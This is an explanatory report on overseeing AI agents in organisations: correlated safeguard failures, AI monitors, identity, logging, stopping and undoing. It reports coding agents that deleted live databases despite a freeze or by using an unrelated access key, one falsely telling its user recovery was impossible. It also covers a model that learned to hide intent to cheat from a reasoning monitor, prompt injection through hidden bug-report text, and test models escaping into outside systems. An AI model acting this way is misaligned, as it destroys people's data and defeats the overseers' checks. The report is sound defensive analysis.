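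Over months, staff grant more permission exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and keep the same review requirements while the agent produces more code. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and loosen the controls, so a problem that passes one check becomes more likely to pass the others. Carlucci and colleagues call this *correlated control drift*. Replacing the model can then open a sudden gap in the controls, because staff tuned the monitoring to the old model's behaviour.

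The paper also notes that, in the rules AI developers publish, a named role can expand an agent's deployment but no named role can reduce it. Developers may have someone in that role without saying so. The analysis uses only public documents, and a language model helped suggest the patterns, so it shows how drift could happen, not that it has. Its most useful recommendation is to track the number and age of exceptions, which takes little effort.

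The arithmetic shows why age matters. The number of open exceptions settles at roughly the number granted each month multiplied by the average number of months each one lasts. If the insurer's managers grant ten a month and each lasts three months, about 30 are open at any time, and one person can review them all. If each lasts five years, the number climbs to 600:

10 × 60 = 600

The insurer should therefore give every exception an owner and an expiry date, and let it end automatically unless somebody outside the team renews it. For example, if managers raise the gateway's daily cap after a storm, the cap should return to £20,000 two weeks later without anyone having to reset it.

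The deadline should apply to the agent's power to make payments rather than to the gateway, because switching off a temporary substitute before the permanent fix is ready would leave no protection. If the new mainframe is not ready by the agreed day, the agent loses that power and the clerks take over. The insurer can enforce the deadline only while it employs enough clerks who know how to pay claims, so it should decide how many to keep before it connects the agent.

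## Do added layers of protection make a system safer?

By now the insurer has a gateway, a classifier and clerks between its agent and the overnight payment run. It could also add a monitor, a second AI model that reads the agent's reasoning and flags anything that looks wrong. Each addition should make a bad payment less likely to get through, but by how much depends on whether the safeguards tend to fail at the same time.

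### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose two controls each miss 10% of bad payments. If they fail independently, the second catches nine-tenths of what the first missed, and together they miss:

10% × 10% = 1%

Now suppose something disables both controls 5% of the time, and they work as before the rest of the time. Together they miss about six times as many:

5% + (95% × 1%) ≈ 6%

| Number of controls | Missed with no shared cause | Shared cause 2.5% of the time | Shared cause 5% of the time |
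|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| Two | 1% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 5.1% |

If a shared cause makes every control fail 5% of the time, adding a third control lowers the misses from 6.0% to 5.1%, and no number of further controls could bring them below 5%. Making the shared cause half as common lowers them to 3.5% with just the first two controls. Dung and Mai (2025) calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If the failures always coincided, the ten would be no better than one.

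Shared failures are often less clear-cut than this. Nothing switches the controls off, but the cases that fool one are likely to fool the other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two checkers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their errors:

both wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

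When *ρ* is 0, the errors are unrelated. For two controls that each miss 10%, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × *ρ*, so a correlation of 0.56 again gives about 6%.

The insurer can measure this by showing 200 of the false payments it plants in the clerks' queue to the classifier and the clerks separately. Suppose each misses 20. If their misses are independent, both should miss the same payment in about 2 cases. If both miss the same 12, the correlation is about 0.56, and the second check catches only 40% of the payments the first one missed, even though it catches 90% overall. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts found some overlap of this kind between people and a classifier.

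### Why retrofits fail together

When a single cause disables several safeguards, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*. Don Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) describes a DC-10 airliner that lost its separate hydraulic lines at once. The fire rules for shutdown cables at American nuclear plants guard against the same problem.

Retrofitted controls are especially prone to failing from a common cause because an old system has few places to attach them. The insurer's caps, hold, log and clerks' queue all depend on the gateway, so one stolen administrator password could defeat them all. A bad update from the gateway's supplier could do as much damage by accident, and so could a fault in the network that connects the gateway to other systems. If the classifier and the agent run on the same rented model, the same letter may well mislead both.

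Layers can also rely on the same evidence. In the AI laboratory that Carlucci and colleagues modelled, a reviewer receives the agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it. The reviewer may check whether the code matches the explanation without asking whether the code should do what it does. Over months, the agent also writes many of the tests and documents that people use to judge its later work. A clerk who reads the agent's summary of a claim before the claimant's letter has the same problem.

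### The liner at Fermi 1

An added layer can also cause an accident. Fermi 1 was an experimental reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Late in the project, somebody worried that if the fuel melted, it would collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the nuclear reaction. The engineers added cone-shaped guides to spread the molten fuel and covered them with six liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

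Two of the liners came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them upwards. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that later calculations and experiments indicated they had blocked about 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies. On October 5, 1966, nearly 40% of one assembly and about 25% of the other melted. Radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. According to the NRC's *Fermi*, there was no abnormal release of radiation, but the reactor did not restart for three years and nine months.

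Warning signs had appeared by June, when sodium was leaving some assemblies 20% to 25% hotter than the others. By August the difference was 40% to 47%. Staff suspected that the thermometers were faulty and moved fuel around to test them. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, argues that the designers could have avoided the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. They had considered how the liners would behave in a meltdown, but apparently not in years of ordinary flow. The owners did not put the liners back because they decided that the reactor did not need them.

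### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors a computer for attacks and blocks them. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Geller (2026) reports that security companies want their software in the kernel because it can stop a malicious program there before that program does anything, and because it is harder for an attacker to switch off. But Windows cannot contain a failure in its own kernel, so if Falcon crashes there, the whole computer crashes.

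On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for its security software, Falcon. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of rule could use 21 pieces of information, but Falcon supplied only 20. Until then, every rule had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never tried to read it. One of the new rules needed a specific value, so Falcon read past the end of its data and the computer crashed.

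CrowdStrike had several layers of testing, and the error passed all of them. The automated tests used rules that ignored the 21st value, and the program that checked new rules assumed the value would be there. Several earlier releases had worked, but their rules also ignored the value, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work. Each layer could have caught other mistakes, but none checked whether the 21st value was there.

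The faulty rules were available for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike released them to customers everywhere at about the same time instead of in stages. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, under 1% of all Windows machines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports. Airlines, banks and hospitals stopped work, and Geller puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

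The Falcon outage shows how a popular safeguard can become a common cause of failure. An airline and a hospital that had nothing else in common failed on the same morning because both used Falcon. The outage does not show that customers would have been safer without Falcon, because nobody can count the attacks it had prevented.

### What Microsoft changed

In November 2024 Microsoft said that security companies in its partner programme would have to release updates gradually and watch for problems. It also promised a way to repair machines remotely when they could not start. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages too, and lets customers choose when to receive them.

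The deeper change came two years later, when Microsoft's *What's next* announced on November 17, 2026, that security products on Windows 11 can now watch and block activity from outside the kernel. Windows does the privileged work itself and notifies the security product of events such as a program starting or a file changing. Windows also has ways to recover if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up. CrowdStrike plans to support the new platform in early 2027.

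Specialists told Geller that security programs outside the kernel run more slowly and are easier to tamper with, because malware can run with the same privileges as the product looking for it. They raised most of their concerns before the platform was finished, and its ability to block events may address some of them. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment" its kernel-level protection, so Falcon will evidently stay in the kernel for now. Even so, Microsoft has changed the old system so that an added control has a safer place to attach, which the insurer cannot do with its mainframe.

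### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will always have accidents, however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. A safety device is another part, so it adds interactions of its own.

Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve, itself a safety device, opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling water while coolant was still escaping.

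Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues replied to Perrow by studying organizations that run dangerous, complicated systems with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. On a carrier's deck, people constantly check each other's work, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The researchers concluded that training, open reporting of mistakes and overlapping human checks can manage the complexity that worried Perrow.

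Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more near misses than the optimists' view would suggest. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

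In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards at nuclear sites could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. He described three ways this could happen: common-cause failures, people who relax because somebody else is also checking, and managers who take more risk because they feel protected. In *How a System Backfires* (2008), Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security force and found support for two of the three, including common-cause failure. These are reasons to think before adding guards, but they aren't evidence that more guards have made any particular site less safe. The insurer would make the same mistake as those managers if it raised the agent's daily cap merely because it had bought a monitor.

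Perrow's theory is hard to test because it does not specify how much complexity is too much. Airliners have gained many warning systems while flying has become far safer, so the benefits of added complexity can outweigh its risks. The carrier studies are a weak guide for the insurer for a different reason. A carrier's crew practises landings every day and learns from each one, but the insurer cannot let a £20 million night happen repeatedly for practice.

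Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees that accidents can come from interactions between parts but doesn't think they are inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control, in which designers decide what must never happen and then make sure that people and machines have the authority, information and time to prevent it. A system can fail even when none of its parts is broken. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in 1999 because its software mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still above the ground.

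Leveson also helped produce some of the best evidence that separately written programs don't fail independently. In 1986 John Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain, because some inputs were harder to handle. A backup copy therefore protects against a broken disk but not against mistakes that programmers tend to share.

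Analysts using Leveson's method look for ways each control action could be unsafe, including by coming too late. When Carlucci and colleagues applied it to an AI laboratory, one hazard they found was that an order to stop an agent could arrive after the harm was done. This can happen even when the monitor works, because its alert may wait in a queue or staff may need a meeting to approve the shutdown. Adding a second monitor that sends its alerts to the same queue would not shorten these delays.

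### What an AI monitor adds

A monitor needs to see what the agent sees, which at the insurer means medical letters, bank details and the agent's reasoning about both. If the monitor saves everything it reads, the insurer has a second store of private data to protect, and probably more staff who can open it. If the monitor's supplier runs it elsewhere, the data also leaves the company. The monitor also reads text from strangers, so a claimant's letter could mislead it as well as the agent. It needs enough access to judge a payment, but not the mainframe password or the power to approve anything.

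Using an agent's own model as its monitor is inexpensive, but the model may be too lenient toward its own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models rated an action in a fresh conversation and in one where it appeared as their own work. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own, and the effect was strongest when they really had produced it. In one test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction when the code appeared as its own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 just after leaking them itself. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help. Several of these models are now old, but starting every review in a fresh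 conversation is an easy precaution.

A fresh conversation removes that bias, but not the model's own mistakes. The evidence is mixed on whether using a monitor from a different developer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. Under one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models made more difference.

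Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models that choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Leading models shared far fewer errors with smaller, weaker models (a correlation of 0.07).

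A weaker model can therefore be the better second check, at a price. Suppose the insurer pays a claim automatically only when two models agree, and sends every disagreement to a clerk. The formula gives these rough results if leading models are wrong 8% of the time and smaller ones 34%, as in that study:

| Pair of models | Both wrong | Sent to a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6.5% |
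| One leading and one smaller model | 3.6% | 35% |

The mixed pair lets fewer errors through but gives the clerks more than five times as much work, and tired clerks would soon miss some of the errors it found. Judging answers is also a different task from watching an agent, so the insurer would need to repeat the measurement on its own claims.

Using a monitor's verdicts to train the model it watches creates a different hazard. Training strengthens whatever behaviour draws fewer flags, whether the model is behaving better or making its misbehaviour harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw this in 2025 when they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model cheated less at first, but with more training it went on cheating while its reasoning stopped showing the intention, so the monitor became less useful even as it reported fewer problems.

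The insurer does not train its model, but its staff could make a similar mistake by rewriting the agent's instructions until the flags stop. To tell whether the agent has improved, they need a check they did not use when making the changes, such as the clerks' own decisions on a random sample of claims.

### Questions to ask before adding a layer

Before the insurer buys a monitor, it should ask what the monitor could break. A monitor with the power to cancel payments could, after a faulty update, refuse every claim on the day after a storm. If it could only extend the gateway's hold, the same fault would delay the payments, and clerks could release them. The insurer should also try each update on a few claims before using it on all of them.

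The engineers should then list what the monitor would share with the existing safeguards, including its network, administrator, supplier, model and evidence. The list may show that a simpler addition would protect the system better. For example, the finance department could use its own computer and password to compare the held payments with a list of bank accounts that changed that week. This check is less sophisticated than an AI model, but a stolen gateway password or a misleading letter would be less likely to defeat it.

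Finally, the insurer has to decide what happens when the monitor fails. If the monitor stops working, the agent's payments should stay on hold, because a claimant can usually wait another day. A hospital might instead let a system keep releasing urgent medicines without its monitor. A silent failure is worse, because a monitor that has stopped flagging anything looks the same as one with nothing to flag. The insurer can send the monitor a planted bad payment every morning and call an engineer if no alert follows. It can also switch the monitor off on a quiet day, with the clerks ready to take over, to see what else stops working.

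## Can ordinary organizations oversee the AI agents they use?

Every response to a missing control, except holding back, requires the organization to install something in its place. A gateway needs engineers to build it, and planted payments need staff to check the results. But many organizations buy an agent from one company, run it on another company's computers and employ nobody to secure it. Three accidents with coding agents show how this arrangement can go wrong even on modern systems.

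### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. He declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback was impossible, but he later used one to recover the data. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the system had no checkpoint between the agent and the database to enforce it. Replit's chief executive announced that the service would automatically separate the live database from the development one and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

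Early in 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs free data courses, was using Claude Code to set up a website with Terraform. Terraform creates and removes cloud equipment, and it relies on a file that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file behind, so the agent created duplicates of existing equipment. When Grigorev supplied the old file, the agent tried to clean up by telling Terraform to destroy everything on the list, including the live course platform. This deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. The main gap was the lack of a reliable way to undo the deletion, since whoever could delete the database could also delete its backups. Amazon found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it in about a day. Grigorev then added deletion protection and independent backups, began testing regularly that the backups could be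 restored, and stopped letting the agent run Terraform.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a login problem while working on a test copy. The agent searched other files, found an access key created for managing web addresses, and used it to delete the storage that held the live data and its backups. This took nine seconds. The first failure was one of identity, because the key was not tied to anyone in particular and allowed far more than its purpose required. Railway, the hosting company, already delayed deletions made through its website, but the agent had used an older route that deleted data immediately. Railway recovered the data and added the delay to the older route.

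In each case, the data was recovered from a copy that the hosting company held. An insurer that runs its own mainframe has no hosting company to turn to for a copy. These cases cannot show how common such accidents are, because most companies that lose a database do not disclose it publicly.

### What the makers of agents document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what customers can buy. It covers 30 widely used agents: 12 chat products, 5 that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents and demonstrations, but found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries.

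| Feature | Agents that document it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |
| Sandbox or isolated machine | 9 |
| Detailed record of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Way to pause or stop | 20 |

The researchers did not test the agents, so a missing entry may mean that a feature exists but the maker never described it. They invited every company to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, and some makers have probably added features since. But customers choosing an agent have to rely on much the same documents, so they cannot plan to use a stop button that its maker has not described.

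The business platforms had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for the chat products. Seven of the 13 platforms offered optional guardrails but documented no sandbox or other containment. Their makers largely leave safety to customers, who may have expected the product to include it.

### Identity

Many organizations choose to use shared accounts like the mainframe's, even though they have modern systems. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo describe employees who give an agent their own passwords, or run it on their own computers under their own accounts. The agent can then do whatever the employee can, and its actions appear in the logs as the employee's. Developers also give agents fixed access keys that remain valid for months. Anyone who finds such a key can use it, as happened at PocketOS.

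Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials that cover only its task. Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0, a common standard, lets a person grant a program limited access without giving it a password. A newer addition requires the program to prove it holds a matching secret, so a stolen credential is useless without that secret. A key limited to managing web addresses would have stopped the PocketOS deletion even if nobody had noticed the agent attempting it.

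The mainframe cannot read any of these credentials, so the advice works only as far as the insurer's gateway. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries advise factories and utilities to keep logs that distinguish the AI's identity from that of any person or ordinary machine. The gateway's log would do this.

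NIST's project on agent identity has not yet produced a finished guide, so organizations that want a tested design to copy will have to wait. On its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, summarizes the comments on the draft by Booth and colleagues and invites more.

Surveys suggest that few organizations know which agents they have. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, reported in early 2026 that about a fifth of the organizations it surveyed kept a live list of their agents, and that 28% could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person across all their systems. A company that sells identity software paid for the survey, which had fewer than 300 respondents, all describing their own employers. Independent figures are scarce, so these numbers are only a rough sign of a large gap. Making the list needs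 no new technology. The insurer could start by asking each department which agents it uses and checking the answers against its software bills.

The insurer will also deal with other people's agents. Six of the 30 agents in the index identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so if a customer's agent files a claim online, the insurer may mistake it for the customer. Only one agent in the index, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests, and a website can recognize it by checking each signature against a published key. An unsigned request could come from a person or from any of the other agents.

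### A point of passage

A purchased agent may come with a flawed checkpoint that looks sound. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two commercial agent products that their team at IBM Research tried to break into during 2025. One read bug reports and proposed fixes, and the other let customers build their own agents. Both came from companies with stricter development rules than a typical open-source project, but the testers gained control of the machine running each one.

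The bug-fixing agent had a checkpoint that let it run only commands on an approved list. Its developers had drawn up the list from commands the agent often used in performance tests. But some of these commands had little-known features that could start other programs. Because the list restricted only the names of commands, an attacker could use approved ones to run almost anything. The attacker only had to write a bug report with instructions hidden from human readers, then wait for a developer to ask the agent for help.

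A second barrier, the container the agent ran in, should have limited the damage. A container is meant to separate a program from the rest of the machine, but this one could connect to outside computers and to storage that held other customers' code. The second product had similar faults, and one user's data could remain for the next user. Its makers had set few limits because they saw it as a place to experiment and expected customers to add safeguards before real use. The customer and the supplier could each have assumed that the other was responsible for safeguards.

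Two products are too few to represent the market, and suppliers have had more than a year to improve. Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw as it stood in February 2026 and found more layers of defence, including containers for many of its tools. But its main session ran outside a container by default, and its permissions were spread across so many overlapping settings that an owner could easily weaken them by mistake.

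Better barriers can be easy to install. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) describes a package of three existing controls for coding agents that a developer can add with one command. The package restricts the agent's tools, scans add-ons before installation and runs the agent in a sandbox. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on the agent and any program it starts, and nobody can lift them until the session ends. In 23 tests, the packaged controls worked as well as the same controls installed directly on commercial agents.

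These tests only checked whether each control worked at all, and Gore did not try sophisticated attacks. Gore also dropped filters that look for malicious text because they slowed the agent too much and were not mature enough. Even so, the result is encouraging for organizations without security specialists. Eykholt and colleagues likewise want researchers to supply ready-made sandboxes so that developers don't have to be experts.

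A sandbox protects the computer the agent runs on, but the insurer's agent must reach outside it to pay a claim. For old industrial equipment, CISA prefers that the old system send data out without ever giving the AI a lasting connection in. The insurer could copy the day's claim files to a separate machine each night and let the agent work on the copies. This suits old systems because nearly any mainframe can export a file, but the agent cannot enter payments this way, so a clerk or a gateway still has to do that.

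### Records

Twelve of the 30 agents in the index have no documented usage monitoring, or only warn users who are nearing their usage limit. Six show a summary of their reasoning but no detailed record of their actions. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public information whether customers can examine individual runs.

A customer's existing security software may not fill the gap. One development team in the IBM study had relied on the monitoring that already protected its other programs. It looked for suspicious connections from outside, but the agent's commands came from a trusted machine inside, so it raised no alarm. The ordinary logs would have recorded what the agent did to the computer, but the agent's sequence of reasoning, actions and results was not always saved, so an investigator could have found the damage without learning which document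 caused it.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related failure. A company gives an agent broad power over purchasing, and an attacker who takes over one of the agent's minor tools gets it to change contracts and approve payments. The log looks normal because the trusted agent took each action. A complete record of actions is therefore of little use unless it also shows what prompted them.

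The insurer can create much of this record without changing the mainframe. For each claim, the gateway could save the documents the agent received, the version of the model, the request it made and the mainframe's response. An auditor could then pick 20 payments from last month and ask staff to explain each one from the saved files. If they can explain only 12, the insurer has found a problem that would cost more to discover in a lawsuit. The files would contain medical and bank details, so the insurer should limit who can read them and delete them on a schedule.

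### Stopping

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*.

Not all agent products let users stop an agent or intervene in its work. Four agents in the index can work on their own but had no documented stop mechanism: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Two of the five browser agents gave users little or no way to intervene once a task had begun.

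Organizations are also unprepared. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, more than half of the respondents did not know how quickly their organization could halt an AI system during a security incident. The question covered all AI systems, not just agents. Some of these respondents may work for organizations that could halt one quickly, but a stop procedure is of little use if the people on duty don't know about it.

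The harm done before an agent stops depends on how fast it works and how long people take to notice and act. The insurer's unlimited agent, entering 10,000 payments of £2,000 over an eight-hour day, would enter £2.5 million an hour:

10,000 × £2,000 ÷ 8 = £2.5 million

If each payment left immediately, a half-hour delay in stopping the agent would cost £1.25 million. Overnight batches help because no money moves until the run begins.

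To meet Nadella's demand, the insurer would have to be able to stop the queued payments as well as the agent. The gateway could keep the agent's payments out of the mainframe until the clerks' nightly run has finished, then release them for a second run. Before their release, an authorized person could cancel them all without making other claimants wait longer. This is a shorter version of the gateway's 24-hour hold, and the insurer could use both.

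Stopping the second run after it has begun is harder. Such programs often save their progress at intervals so they can resume after a fault. An operator could halt the run at one of those points, and staff would then compare the payments already sent with the claims marked as paid. If the program saves nothing until the end, halting it could leave the records inconsistent, and letting it finish might be safer. The insurer should find out which kind of program it has by halting a run on a test copy.

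Someone with the authority to cancel the run also has to be available when it starts, which may be at ten at night, and someone else has to cover holidays. For a small company, staffing this rota may cost more than the software.

A staff rota would not have helped PocketOS, because nobody could have reacted in time to a deletion that took nine seconds. Actions that are both fast and destructive need a limit or an automatic delay.

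CISA also recommends preparing a way to return to manual work or older automation whenever an AI system fails. Old systems are well suited to this because they worked without AI for decades, but only if the staff who ran them are still there.

### Undoing

The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* calls for kill switches, rollback and a return to the last known safe state. These controls are sensible on a system that only one agent uses, but restoring last night's copy of an insurer's mainframe would also erase the work its clerks had done since then.

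A better method is to restore the copy on a separate machine and compare it with the live records. The gateway's log shows which claims the agent touched, so staff can look up their earlier contents and correct them one by one. Suppose the agent changed 300 claim files and a clerk needs four minutes for each. The repair would take 20 hours of work:

300 × 4 ÷ 60 = 20

Repairing records that an agent has damaged requires only backups and a log, which an ordinary company can manage. The backups must be somewhere the agent's credentials cannot reach, as Grigorev and PocketOS learned, and someone must regularly test restoring them. This method cannot recover money or take back a letter that a claimant has already read.

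### What the supplier keeps

The company that supplies the model controls some of the means of oversight, and its customers cannot build these themselves.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organizations to monitor an agent's internal reasoning as well as its inputs and outputs. But some suppliers show customers only a summary of this reasoning, partly because a competitor could use the full text to train its own model, so a customer's monitor cannot check what the summary leaves out.

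Organizations also have limited control over changes to the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Businesses that connect their own software to a model can often keep using a fixed, dated version until the supplier retires it. HubSpot's platform, by contrast, selects the model automatically. A new version might interpret a policy clause differently, and the insurer's earlier evidence about error rates would then no longer apply.

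Testing each version from the beginning would take 500 hours if clerks decide 3,000 sample claims at ten minutes each. The insurer can avoid most of that work by keeping the claims and the clerks' decisions. It runs the new version on the same claims, and clerks review only those where its answer differs from theirs. If 5% differ, they review 150 claims, which takes 25 hours. The insurer should add recent claims each time, because an old sample will not include a new policy or a new kind of fraud.

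Suppliers also monitor how customers use their models, usually under rules that customers cannot see. They look for misuse such as hacking and weapons research, not for errors such as misread travel policies, so the insurer should not count this monitoring as one of its own safeguards. The supplier might also mistake the insurer's work for misuse and suspend its account.

Changing supplier may not help much. Nearly all the agents in the index depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so products from different suppliers can share a model and its faults. Another problem, as Staufer and colleagues point out, is that the platform's maker cannot foresee every use of its product and the business using it cannot inspect the model.

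An organization can recover some control through its contract with the supplier. CISA advises owners of industrial equipment to require suppliers to explain the AI in their products, report any sign that it gives improper advice or takes inappropriate action, and let the operator switch AI features off. The insurer could also ask for notice before a model changes. A government or a large bank may get such terms, but a small insurer will probably have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

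An organization could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. It would then see all the reasoning the model writes out, keep the same version for as long as it liked and store every record itself. But it would need suitable machines and people to maintain them, and it would lose whatever protection the supplier's monitoring gave. This is a realistic choice for a company that already runs a data centre, but less so for one that struggles to find staff for its mainframe.

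### Tasks that need less oversight

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this rules out the insurer's agent, which handles medical letters and pays out money. The insurer could argue that a £500 cap makes each payment low-risk, but the letters would still be sensitive.

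An old system cannot support several of the agencies' other recommendations, such as requiring a fresh cryptographic proof from the agent before every privileged action and checking its identity continuously. A company with a mainframe and no engineers to build a gateway cannot do either, so the limit on tasks is the part of the guidance most useful to it.

Such a company can still have an agent draft decisions from exported claim files, since the agent then needs no account on the mainframe. The agencies also suggest considering simpler solutions first. If most of the backlog is claims under £50 for delayed luggage, a fixed rule that pays them on proof of delay might clear it without an agent.

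## What happened when AI laboratories added oversight to their own systems

AI laboratories employ security specialists and wrote much of the software their agents work in, so oversight should be easier for them than for an insurer. But their agents also place greater demands on controls, because laboratories run their newest models before anyone knows what those models can do. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered other organizations' computer systems. Meta reported something similar in the following weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

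The tests measured how well the models could attack computers. Both companies had run them without the filters that block such work in their commercial products, because the filters would also have prevented them from measuring that ability. A test like this cannot use a filter, its ideal control, even on new equipment, so the company needs a substitute, such as an environment the model cannot escape or a monitor that can end the test. Both companies had relied mostly on the environment.

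After its models entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI hosting company, OpenAI ran an experiment that suggests ordinary safeguards would have helped a great deal. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. This is reassuring for customers, though OpenAI measured the reduction on only one kind of test.

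### Monitoring that left out the tests

By March 2026 OpenAI was monitoring about 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. One of its strongest models read each conversation in full, including the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from unusual setups or from programs on employees' own machines.

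None of these monitors ran on the tests that led to the breach. The 99.9% was a share of coding traffic, so it did not measure how many tests OpenAI monitored. In August OpenAI described its earlier coverage of internal coding as "a significant majority", which is a weaker claim than 99.9%.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had prioritized the agents its staff used and training runs for its most capable models. It considered these the riskiest because they could combine advanced abilities with access to tools and sensitive systems. By that standard, a test in a sealed environment would have looked safer, provided the environment stayed sealed.

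OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. This may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make it better at spotting the same kind of behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next incident. The alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and OpenAI had already received several alerts.

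### Warnings in May and June

The first warning came in late May, about six weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a channel that nobody had intended for that use. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research systems. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue.

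The staff had traced the activity to a test of hacking ability, but that did not make it safe. The advice may have seemed reasonable at the time because such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so tracing an alert to one can feel like explaining it.

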